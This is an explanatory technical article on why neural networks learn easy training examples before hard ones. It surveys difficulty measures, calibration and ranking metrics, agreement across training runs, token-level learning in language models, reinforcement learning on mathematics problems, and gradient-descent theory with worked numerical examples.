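# Why neural networks learn easy examples before hard ones, and what that order does to their confidence

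## What counts as an easy example, and how confidence is measured

A neural network that classifies images or text learns some of its labelled examples within a few passes through the training data and keeps getting them right, but it fits others only near the end of training. With every prediction it also outputs a probability, which users commonly read as its confidence. These probabilities keep changing throughout training, even for examples the network fitted long before, so the order of learning and the quality of confidence are connected. Researchers use the terms for both loosely. "Easy" has several meanings in the literature, and confidence can be good in one respect and bad in another.

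### How a training step works

For each input the network computes one number per class, the class score z (also known as a logit). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

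Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. Each step draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of each example's loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. It then adds up the gradients and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

At the level of the class scores the gradient has a very simple form. Let y be the label written as a list of numbers, 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. For a labelled class c the loss equals −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its derivative with respect to any score is

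∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

that is, the predicted probabilities minus the label. The gradient on the weights is this error multiplied, class by class, by the effect of the weights on each score. Take a photograph of a dog in a problem with three classes. If the network already gives "dog" 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, the errors are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the photograph hardly affects the step. If it gives "dog" 0.10, "cat" 0.80 and "horse" 0.10, the errors are −0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. As training proceeds, the examples not yet fitted supply more and more of each update.

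A small gradient also limits how much an example can affect learning on the others. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, showed that removing one example from a batch changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. An example with a large gradient may still have little effect on the others, because large gradients from different examples can cancel.

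An example's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. With two classes, a margin of 3 gives the correct class a probability of 0.953, and a margin of 6 gives it 0.998. A network has reached interpolation when it classifies every training example correctly, which *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) describes as all training margins being positive. Training does not stop there by itself, because the error shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero at any finite margin, and the gradient continues to push towards larger margins.

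### Four measures of difficulty

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that data difficulty has no universally accepted rigorous definition. Research on the order of learning relies mainly on four measures.

Learning time is the most direct. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, define it as the training step from which the network's prediction matches its final prediction and never departs from it again. For a training example that the network ends up fitting, this is the point after which it keeps predicting the label correctly. Because the definition refers to the final prediction and not to the label, it works for test examples too. A variant places learning time at the centre of the drop in the example's loss. Easy examples are then those with early learning times and hard examples those with late ones, and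 the words have that meaning here unless a study defines difficulty differently. (Baldock and colleagues also propose prediction depth, the layer of the finished network at which its answer settles.)

A second measure counts how often the network forgets an example it had learned. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, recorded a forgetting event whenever an example went from correct to incorrect between two of its appearances in a batch. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network never forgot 91.7% of the training examples in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the share was 31.3%. The rank correlation between an example's number of forgetting events and when the network first got it right was only 0.56, so learning an example early is a weak sign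 that the network will retain it. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) notes that an example the network never gets right also has a count of zero, the same as the easiest examples. Toneva and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking such examples as forgotten infinitely often.

Early error size, which Paul and colleagues introduced as EL2N, is the length of the error vector p − y after a few epochs, averaged over several runs. For the two dog predictions above, it would be 0.02 and 1.21. Measuring it takes little compute because the runs don't have to be finished.

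Another measure, held-out accuracy, is how often networks classify an example correctly when they have not trained on it. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew random subsets containing between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-10, trained 2,000 networks at each subset size, and tested each network on the examples its subset had left out. An example's score is its average accuracy over all subset sizes. A photograph that resembles many others with the same label gets a high score, because networks usually classify it correctly even when trained on small subsets.

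Whether "networks learn easy examples early" is a finding depends on which of these measures defines "easy". If easy means early learning time, the sentence is true by definition. Early error size has nearly the same problem, because an example with a large error at epoch ten is, nearly by construction, one the network has not yet learned. Forgetting counts come from the same training history as learning time, so some of their agreement is also built in. Held-out accuracy avoids this circularity because it comes from networks that never trained on the example, so its correlation with learning time is not guaranteed by definition. Jiang and colleagues compared held-out accuracy with the probability assigned to the correct class, averaged from the start of training up to a given epoch, and found a rank correlation that peaked at about 0.9.

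Experimenters can also avoid this circularity by fixing the difficulty beforehand, either by altering some labels on purpose or by computing it from the data without the network under study. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes data-based measures, such as similarity to other data points, from measures based on the network's behaviour. Data-based measures can correlate only weakly with accuracy, though. When Jiang and colleagues scored images by their position relative to their neighbours in raw pixel space, the rank correlation with held-out accuracy never exceeded about 0.15 on CIFAR-10 or its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

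In practice, the measures of difficulty overlap heavily. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 forty times and found that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among difficulty scores. The scores were also noisy. When each score was averaged over five runs and compared with its average over another five, the median example's rank shifted by 3 to 10% of the whole ranking, depending on the score.

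An example's difficulty also depends on the network learning it. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) further trained two pretrained networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, on retinal scans. They measured how quickly each network forgot each scan after first getting it right. The rank correlations were 0.45 and 0.59 between runs of the same design, but only 0.30 between the two designs.

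### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Examples can get the same difficulty score for quite different reasons. Jiang and colleagues inspected the images with the lowest held-out accuracy and found that some were probably mislabelled and some were ambiguous, with an object that was hard to make out or easy to confuse with another class. Others were correctly labelled but showed the object in an unusual form, such as a fallen bottle or a burning forest. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, add outliers, which are inputs from outside the data distribution. They tested 13 scoring methods on eight artificially produced types of hardness. The methods detected randomly mislabelled images and images from an unrelated dataset much more easily than atypical views or plausible labelling mistakes, such as a car labelled as a truck. You can't tell from any of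 the scores which type of hardness a dataset contains.

Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and retrained on the rest. Test accuracy rose at first because the lowest-scoring images were mostly mislabelled. It began to fall once they had removed about 10,000, because the next images were correctly labelled but rare.

How confident a network should be depends on the kind of example. Once it has learned a rare but clear image, it should be highly confident in the label. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong on an ambiguous input, so its confidence should stay below one. High confidence in a wrong label is a mistake. Yet the gradient p − y contains only the predicted probability and the recorded label,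 so cross-entropy training pushes the probability of that label towards one in all three cases.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, because one right or wrong outcome cannot show whether 0.8 was the proper confidence for that prediction.

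The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 85 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.60, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

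The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident network could produce the same 0.05. ECE also depends heavily on the data used to compute it. On a training set that the network has interpolated, accuracy is 1 in every group, so ECE is one minus the average confidence. Further training that raises confidence then improves calibration on the training set. On test data, where the network still makes mistakes, the same rise worsens calibration wherever confidence already exceeds accuracy.

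### Ranking

Confidence is also used to decide which predictions to trust. In selective prediction, the network answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to, say, a human expert. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example in which a network trained on CIFAR-100 had a risk of about 0.29 when it answered everything and about 0.06 when it answered only the more confident half. If every error had lower confidence than every correct prediction, the risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 0.71.

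The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the k most confident predictions, averaged over every k from one to the total. Even a perfect ordering has some area, because full coverage includes the errors. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable area, which is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) for an overall error rate r. They call the remainder the excess area (E-AURC), which is zero for a perfect ordering.

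Four predictions are enough to show how ranking differs from calibration. In the table, two networks each make four predictions on a problem with several classes and get two right. Each network's four predictions fall into one confidence group.

| | Confidences | Outcomes in the same order | ECE | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.475 | 0 |
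| Network B | 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | wrong, wrong, right, right | 0 | 0.583 |

Network A is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.975 and an accuracy of 0.5, but a threshold at 0.975 separates all its correct answers from its errors. Network B has an average confidence of exactly 0.5 and is right half of the time, but the more confident half of its predictions are all wrong. Its error rates among the top one, two, three and four predictions are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.792. The best possible order gives 0.208, and the difference is the E-AURC. Network B's ECE is zero only because of how the predictions are grouped, and narrower groups would raise it. Even in a larger sample, though, a network that gave every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have an ECE of zero and no ability to rank its predictions.

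For the same reason, correcting calibration may leave the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all class scores by one number fitted on held-out data. It never changes which class the network predicts, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that with two options it cannot change the ranking either. With three classes, the ranking can change. For example, a prediction with class probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 ranks above one with 0.51, 0.49 and almost zero, but dividing the scores by two changes the top probabilities to 0.48 and about 0.50, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot found that such reversals are too uncommon to improve the ranking much. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a case in which temperature scaling even raised ECE, from 0.035 to 0.043, while the measure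 of ranking stayed at 0.722.

E-AURC has its own flaws. It gives heavy weight to the most confident errors, because an error at the top of the ranking counts in the error rate at every coverage level, including those that average only a few predictions. Among four predictions, an error in first place adds 0.52 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.06. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which a few very confident errors gave the method with better accuracy and better ranking a worse AURC. Those errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so a few wrong test labels can distort the measure. E-AURC also still depends on the classifier's accuracy, despite the subtraction. This makes it hard to compare checkpoints, copies of the network's weights saved during training,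 because accuracy and ranking usually change together from one checkpoint to the next. The paper proposes an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of by the number accepted, and so weights each error in proportion to its rank.

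## Repeated training runs: which examples are learned first

Training runs of the same network on the same data start from different random weights and use different random batches. If these random differences determined the order of learning, each run would learn different examples first. To test this, researchers train many networks and compare which examples each has learned by the same point in training.

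### Agreement between runs

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, did this with sets of up to 100 networks. Their agreement score for an example (in full, true-positive agreement) is the share of the N networks that classify it correctly after e epochs:

agreementₑ(x) = (number of networks that classify x correctly after e epochs) / N

If all the networks got the same examples right, every example would score either 0 or 1. If each network got its own random set of examples right, the scores would cluster around the average accuracy. For 27 such networks, each right half of the time, about 95% of the scores would lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance that all 27 get a given example right would be one in 134 million.

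The largest experiment trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Before training, each image's score, the share of networks that classified it correctly, was near chance. Within a few epochs, most images had scores near 0, a small group had scores near 1, and few were in between. Further training moved images from the peak at 0 to the peak at 1. Validation images, which no network had trained on, showed the same pattern. The networks also tended to agree on their wrong answers. Hacohen and colleagues measured this with a second score, the largest share of networks that gave an image the same label, right or wrong.

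As a baseline, they simulated networks with the same accuracy but independent errors, which gave a single peak that moved upwards as accuracy rose. Any difference in difficulty between images would widen this peak, so the baseline is easy to reject. Two peaks are much stronger evidence, because they appear only if, on almost every image, nearly all networks succeed or nearly all fail.

An example's accessibility score is its agreement averaged over all of training, so examples the networks learn earlier score higher. The scores from two separate sets of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The learning order also depends little on which images the networks train on. The researchers split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained 100 networks on each part. Networks trained on different parts learned the shared test images in almost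 exactly the same order.

The order shared across runs is partly an order of classes. On a five-class set of small mammals from CIFAR-100, only images from two classes reached full agreement among the networks at the beginning, because the networks at first predicted only some of the labels. An image can therefore count as learned early partly because the network gives its label to many images early in training.

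### Agreement between different architectures

Different architectures learn at different speeds, so Hacohen and colleagues compared them at moments of equal accuracy. They took a majority vote of 27 ResNet-50 networks and another of 22 copies of AlexNet, an older and weaker design whose final error rate was 45%, compared with 24% for ResNet-50. As accuracy rose, the number of images that both votes classified correctly grew, while the number that only one classified correctly stayed low. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 first learned the remaining images that AlexNet already classified correctly, then learned ones that AlexNet got wrong.

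The table gives the correlations between accessibility scores. AdaBoost, in the last two rows, is a learning method without a neural network.

| Learners compared | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| VGG-19 and a reduced VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| VGG-19 and a reduced VGG | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |
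| Reduced VGG and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Reduced VGG and AdaBoost on features from another network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

All the neural networks in the table are convolutional. Daga and Ramu found much less agreement in forgetting speeds between a convolutional network and a transformer. Noise explains part of the gap, since even runs of the same design agreed only moderately. Agreement as high as 0.97 may still be limited to networks that process images in similar ways.

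Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, measured difficulty by loss instead of correctness. They averaged each image's loss early in training over ten runs and called the lowest tenth easy and the highest tenth hard. Four architectures trained on ImageNet shared far more of their easy and hard images than the 10% expected by chance. The easy images looked alike, while the hard ones were diverse. For example, the average of 500 hard horse images from CIFAR-10 was more uniform than the average of 500 easy or random ones.

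On CIFAR-10, the easy tenth at the start of training shared only 13 to 24% of its images with the easy tenth at the end, depending on the architecture. For the hard tenth, the overlap was 17 to 28%. A low loss means a high probability for the label, so most of the images to whose labels the finished network gives the highest probability are not the ones it fitted first. The comparison is fragile because a network that has fitted almost all of its training images has a tiny loss on most of them, so small fluctuations can decide which images fall into the tenth with the lowest loss.

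### Data without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues found the two peaks in every natural dataset they tried, including questions from a programming forum, and with many different learning rates, optimizers and batch sizes. The shared order disappeared only in data they constructed themselves.

One constructed dataset consisted of Gabor patches (small blurred patterns of stripes) in twelve partly overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. As a hundred networks learned to classify them, the agreement scores formed a single peak that moved slowly towards 1. A partial two-peak pattern appeared only on test images at the end of training. On another dataset, made of random points from two overlapping clouds in 3,072 dimensions, the scores looked like those of the simulated independent networks.

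The order also disappeared when the researchers kept the photographs of small mammals but shuffled their labels. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but each memorized the images in a different order. The paper measures how two-peaked a distribution is by its kurtosis minus its squared skewness minus one, which is 0 for two sharp peaks and 2 for a normal distribution. During training, this number never rose above 0.22 with the true labels, while with shuffled labels it stayed at 1.07 or higher on the training images.

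So gradient descent on a neural network isn't enough to produce a common order, and the data must also play a part. Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged, so what's missing in that case is the relation between image and label. It is less clear what the artificial images lack. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that natural datasets share some structure that the datasets they constructed don't have, but they don't identify it.

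### Forgetting

In their account, most networks get an example wrong until some epoch and then get it right from then on. In single runs, a network sometimes gets an example right and later gets it wrong, which Toneva and colleagues recorded as a forgetting event. The two findings are compatible because an agreement score averages over many networks at a few points in training, so one network's brief lapse hardly changes it.

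The network tends to forget the same images from run to run. The number of times it forgot each image had an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of runs, and totals over two sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. To measure how much forgetting happens by chance, the researchers shuffled the gradients from a real run and used them as random updates. Under these updates the network forgot an image at most twice, and usually less than once. In the real runs, the more often the network forgot an image, the further its output tended to be from the correct answer at those moments, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between the number of forgetting events and the average margin.

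The architecture also affects how many images are never forgotten. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same way, the share of never-forgotten images fell by 16 percentage points, to 75.3%. The rearranged images contain the same information, but a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the rearrangement breaks up those patterns.

To test how the two kinds of image depend on each other, Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained on each group in turn for 20 epochs. While the network trained on the forgettable images, it lost very little accuracy on the never-forgotten ones. While it trained on the never-forgotten images, its accuracy on the forgettable ones fell sharply, and by more than accuracy on one random group fell during training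 on another. The hard images seem to teach the network what it needs for the easy ones, but they also require something that the easy ones don't teach.

### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues asked whether the order in which a network learns images is related to how the finished network processes them. Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers. At several layers, the researchers found the 30 training images with the most similar numbers and took the most common class among them as a prediction. They call this a k-nearest-neighbour probe. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which the probe's predictions all match the network's final answer. A depth of 0 means that they match from the raw pixels onward.

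The researchers trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of each dataset, so that every image was sometimes in the training set and sometimes held out. Across four datasets and three architectures, images with a low prediction depth were learned earlier on average. Prediction depth varied little between random seeds, and it was more similar between the two convolutional networks than between either of them and the fully connected one.

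The lower a test image's depth in one network, the more other networks agreed on its class. The researchers found this in a separate set of 25 networks by measuring each image's depth in one and counting how many of the other 24 gave the most common answer. The pattern held whether or not that answer was correct, so networks can make the same confident-looking mistake on an image that clearly resembles the wrong class.

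An image's depth can depend on whether the network trained on it, and comparing the two depths separates kinds of difficulty that learning time does not distinguish. A mislabelled image, or a bird photographed against a blue sky that looks like an aeroplane, tends to settle in an early layer when held out, usually on the wrong class, and in a late layer when the network has trained on its label. Other images show the opposite pattern. They are easy to connect with their class once the label is known, but ambiguous without it. For the 100 most extreme of these, the finished networks were right 25% of the time, while the vote after layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This can't be used to correct predictions on new images, because selecting the 100 required knowing their depth after training on their labels.

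On CIFAR-10 test images, prediction depth also had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest class scores, measured on a logarithmic scale. Networks therefore usually end up with larger gaps and higher confidence on images whose predictions settle in early layers, and they tend to learn these images early in training too. Kishida and Nakayama found only a weak link between early and final loss, but they looked at the extreme tenths of the training set, whereas this correlation covers the whole range of test images.

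### Examples that simpler classifiers can learn

Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, compared deep networks during training with simpler, shallow models that were fully trained. They found that in the early epochs the deep networks learned the examples that the shallow models could classify. However, every dataset had some examples that a shallow model learned but the deep network did not.

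Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier accounts for. Such a classifier adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. The measure uses mutual information, I(F;Y), which is the amount by which knowing the network's prediction F reduces uncertainty about the label Y. I(F;Y|L) is the amount by which F still reduces it for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction L. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains:

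μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

If the network adds nothing to the linear classifier, I(F;Y|L) is zero and μ equals the network's whole performance. The researchers measured μ at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. On one task, separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier that performed as well as the linear one explained 31%.

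The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier. Several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task, and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network at that step, but they did not select the random classifier this way. Still, it is far from obvious that any linear classifier would match a deep network so closely. They found the same pattern on two other image tasks and a synthetic one, each of which has a single best linear classifier, so no such choice was needed. μ stayed roughly level as training continued until the network fit every training example, so the network kept what it shared with the linear classifier while learning more. All four tasks had only two classes.

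These results seem hard to reconcile with the low correlations for AdaBoost in the table above. AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers, here linear ones, and combines their votes. Hacohen and colleagues recorded which images the combined vote classified correctly as they added classifiers, up to 100. The order in which AdaBoost learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order for neural networks.

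The results don't conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues, like Mangalam and Prabhu, compared a partly trained network with a finished simple classifier, whereas the AdaBoost comparison concerns the order in which the simple method learns examples. AdaBoost gives each new classifier more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, so its order reflects this reweighting as well as simplicity. Apart from order, Hacohen and colleagues' findings agree with the other two studies, since their networks learned most of the images that AdaBoost did. Hacohen and colleagues also trained a network without non-linear operations, which reached 43% accuracy on the small mammals, against 56% for the full network. The full network first learned roughly the same images as the linear one, then others.

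The AdaBoost result contradicts the stronger claim that easy examples are the typical ones and that any learning method would learn them first. When the researchers replaced AdaBoost's pixel inputs with features from a network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose considerably, but the correlation fell to 0.05. Which examples are simple therefore depends on how the learner represents its input.

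### Single tokens in language models

A language model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Because it has no fixed set of labelled examples, researchers can instead track its loss on particular tokens in particular passages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* for a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The tokens they tracked came from a separate validation set, so a falling loss on them reflects a pattern learned from other text, not memory of the passage.

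Each token's loss tended to stay on a plateau, fall within a limited stretch of training, and then stay on a lower plateau. The researchers described this with a sigmoid curve:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here t is the training step, ℓ_after is the loss on the lower plateau, and Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time τ is the step at which half the drop has happened. The sharpness λ sets how long the drop takes, with the middle 80% spanning about 4.4/λ steps. Real losses are noisy, and some rise again, so the fit also allowed negative Δ.

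Wang and colleagues call the distribution of τ over all tokens the learning-time spectrum. It has a long tail that approximately follows a power law, so the model learns many tokens early and ever fewer later, without any point at which learning is complete. They then gave every token the same average drop, placed at its own learning time, and added up the drops. The sum closely matched the speed at which the model's total loss fell. A smooth loss curve can therefore consist of many separate drops, with its shape depending mainly on when they happen. The average drop also had nearly the same form in web text, mathematics and code, though some of this similarity may come from fitting the same type of curve to every token.

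On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, those from mathematics next, and those from reasoning problems and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones. It also learned a token later the more preceding text it needed to reach 90% of its full predictive performance on that token. This resembles the finding that image networks first learn what a linear classifier can do, since a pattern within a few neighbouring words is simpler than one that spans hundreds.

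There is limited evidence from natural text on whether models learn examples in the same order in different runs. The paper shows selected tokens whose losses fell at similar times in three independent runs. To compare the order across a whole set of examples, it uses a much smaller model and an artificial task, arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, with expressions at difficulty levels from one to ten. One run used equal numbers of training expressions from every level, and another used mostly short expressions. For each test expression, the researchers counted how many others the model had learned before it, and these counts had a correlation of 0.87 between the two runs.

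They describe the order as globally stable but locally variable, because the broad progression was the same in both runs while individual expressions shifted position, more so if they were learned late. The correlation covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 expressions that both models learned during the observed period. Much of it probably comes from length, since both models learned short expressions before long ones, so it may be a poor measure of how well they agree on the order of expressions of equal length. But the two runs differed in their training data as well as by chance, so the correlation may understate how well two runs on the same data would agree.

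### Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

Language models also learn by trial and error after their initial training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A problem's difficulty here is how often the model fails to solve it, and the model can already solve many of the problems when this training begins.

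Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through one such run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 14 checkpoints they had the model answer every problem 32 times. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and the initial ranking of the problems by difficulty largely persisted:

| Training step | Rank correlation with initial success rate |
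|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 7,473 | 0.81 |

The difficulty of problems can change even when their ranking is stable. Of the 270 problems that the model at first solved between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, only 56 were still in that range at the end. Most problems became easier, so they could leave the range and still keep roughly the same order.

Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the other way round, when they counted only changes of at least 0.125 in the success rate. Much of this could be sampling noise, because for a problem that the model solves half of the time, the difference between two success rates from 32 answers each has a standard error of 0.125. When they counted only changes of at least 0.25, the share dropped to 5%.

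Easy problems come first in this setting for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary classification. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, explain that a model can only reinforce a correct answer if it happens to produce one. If it solves a problem with probability π and writes G answers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − π)ᴳ

With eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.6% for a problem the model solves half of the time and 7.7% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. When all eight are wrong, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. In classification, by contrast, the label is always available, and a badly misclassified example produces a large error. The same easy-to-hard order can therefore have different causes, and a ranking that persists within one reinforcement learning run is no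 evidence of why image networks learn in that order.

### What agreement cannot show about cause

Repeated runs with different random seeds show that the seed doesn't determine the broad order in which a network learns examples. But these runs share the same data, loss, training rule and usually the same type of network. Hacohen and colleagues changed the data and the learning method separately, and each change altered the order, so the order must depend on the interaction between the two. These results don't show which property of an example makes a network learn it early.

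In natural data, the properties that might make an example easy occur together. A photograph of a white dog on grass may be easy because the dataset contains many similar photographs, because a simple pattern of colour identifies it, or because the dog is large and clearly visible. Kishida and Nakayama favour the first explanation, arguing that similar images produce similar gradients, which then dominate the early updates. Later work developed this idea under the name gradient coherence. Nakkiran and colleagues emphasize the simplicity of the function the network learns. Under both accounts, the network should learn the white dog early, so observing that it does cannot show which account is right. Language has the same problem, because frequent tokens are often also the ones that need little context to predict.

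Prediction depth doesn't settle the matter either. It correlates with how early an example is learned, but a third property, such as resemblance to other images, could cause both. When Baldock and colleagues intervened by training a network with a loss that doesn't reward large margins, its layers separated the classes only near the output. But they also switched to full batches and a very small learning rate, so the change in the loss may not have caused the effect.

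Wang and colleagues' arithmetic task comes closer to a causal test because the experimenters control the data. The model learned short expressions first even when every level had the same number of expressions, so they don't need to be the most common kind to be learned first. But there are far fewer distinct short expressions, and close relatives of each one appear more often in training. In another experiment, the researchers stopped training partway and moved ten percentage points of the sampling probability to expressions that the model was about to learn. The model then reached a target level of performance 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, depending on when they intervened. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. When an example is learned therefore depends partly on how often it appears and what else is in the training data.

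## Theory: why gradient descent fits shared patterns first

In the arithmetic experiment, a model learned expressions sooner when related expressions appeared more often in training. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) offers a reason to expect this in any network trained by gradient descent. The explanation starts with how an update combines the gradients of different examples, because examples interact only at that step.

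### Shared directions in the average gradient

With m examples and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent is

w_new = w − η × (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. In directions where many gradients agree, their contributions add up. A direction that appears in only one example's gradient keeps just 1/m of its strength, and opposing gradients cancel. The weights therefore move mostly in directions that lower the loss on many examples at once. An example whose gradient lies in those directions improves at nearly every step, mainly because of the other examples.

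A linear model with six weights, adapted from an example by Chatterjee and Zielinski, shows the size of the effect. Each of four easy examples has a private feature, which no other example has, and a common feature, which all four share. A fifth, hard example has only a private feature. Every feature an example has equals 1, every label is 1, and all weights start at zero. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the example's features. The error r is the label minus the prediction, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the five examples.

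One example in five pushes each private weight, so that weight grows at the rate r/5. Four examples push the common weight, which grows at 4r/5. The prediction for an easy example is the sum of the two and rises at the rate r, while the prediction for the hard example rises at r/5. In the limit of very small steps this gives

easy examples: dr/dt = −r, so r = exp(−t)

hard example: dr/dt = −r/5, so r = exp(−t/5)

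The easy errors reach 0.1 at t = 2.3 and the hard error at t = 11.5. Sharing accounts for only part of this fivefold difference. An easy example has two features instead of one, so its error would shrink twice as fast as the hard one's even without the other three easy examples. Those three examples account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

At the end of training, the common weight is 0.8 and each easy example's private weight is 0.2. For a new example with the common feature and a new private feature, the model predicts 0.8, close to the right answer. Fitting the hard example changes only a weight that no other example uses. This gives a reason for the strong correlation Jiang and colleagues found between early learning and held-out accuracy. If many examples produce the same change in the weights, removing one of them from training makes little difference, and the network will probably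 still classify it correctly.

### Learning speeds and eigenvalues

The same calculation works for any number of examples n. Let K be the matrix whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of two gradients, those of the model's outputs on examples i and j. With squared loss, the errors follow

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that keeps its shape as it shrinks. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt/n), so a larger eigenvalue means faster shrinking. In the five-example case, the pattern of equal errors on the four easy examples has eigenvalue 5. The hard example's error has eigenvalue 1, and so does any difference among the easy examples' errors.

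Speeds therefore belong to patterns of errors and not to single examples. Suppose one of the four easy examples has the wrong label, −1. Its error is then a mixture of the fast pattern and a slow one:

r = 0.5 exp(−t) − 1.5 exp(−t/5)

This error first grows in size from 1 to 1.06, because the other three examples move the common weight in a direction that increases it. It shrinks to 0.1 only at t = 13.5, later than the hard example's error does. The conflict also slows learning on the other three examples, whose errors reach 0.1 at t = 8.1 instead of 2.3. So an example can be hard because no others support it or because similar ones contradict it.

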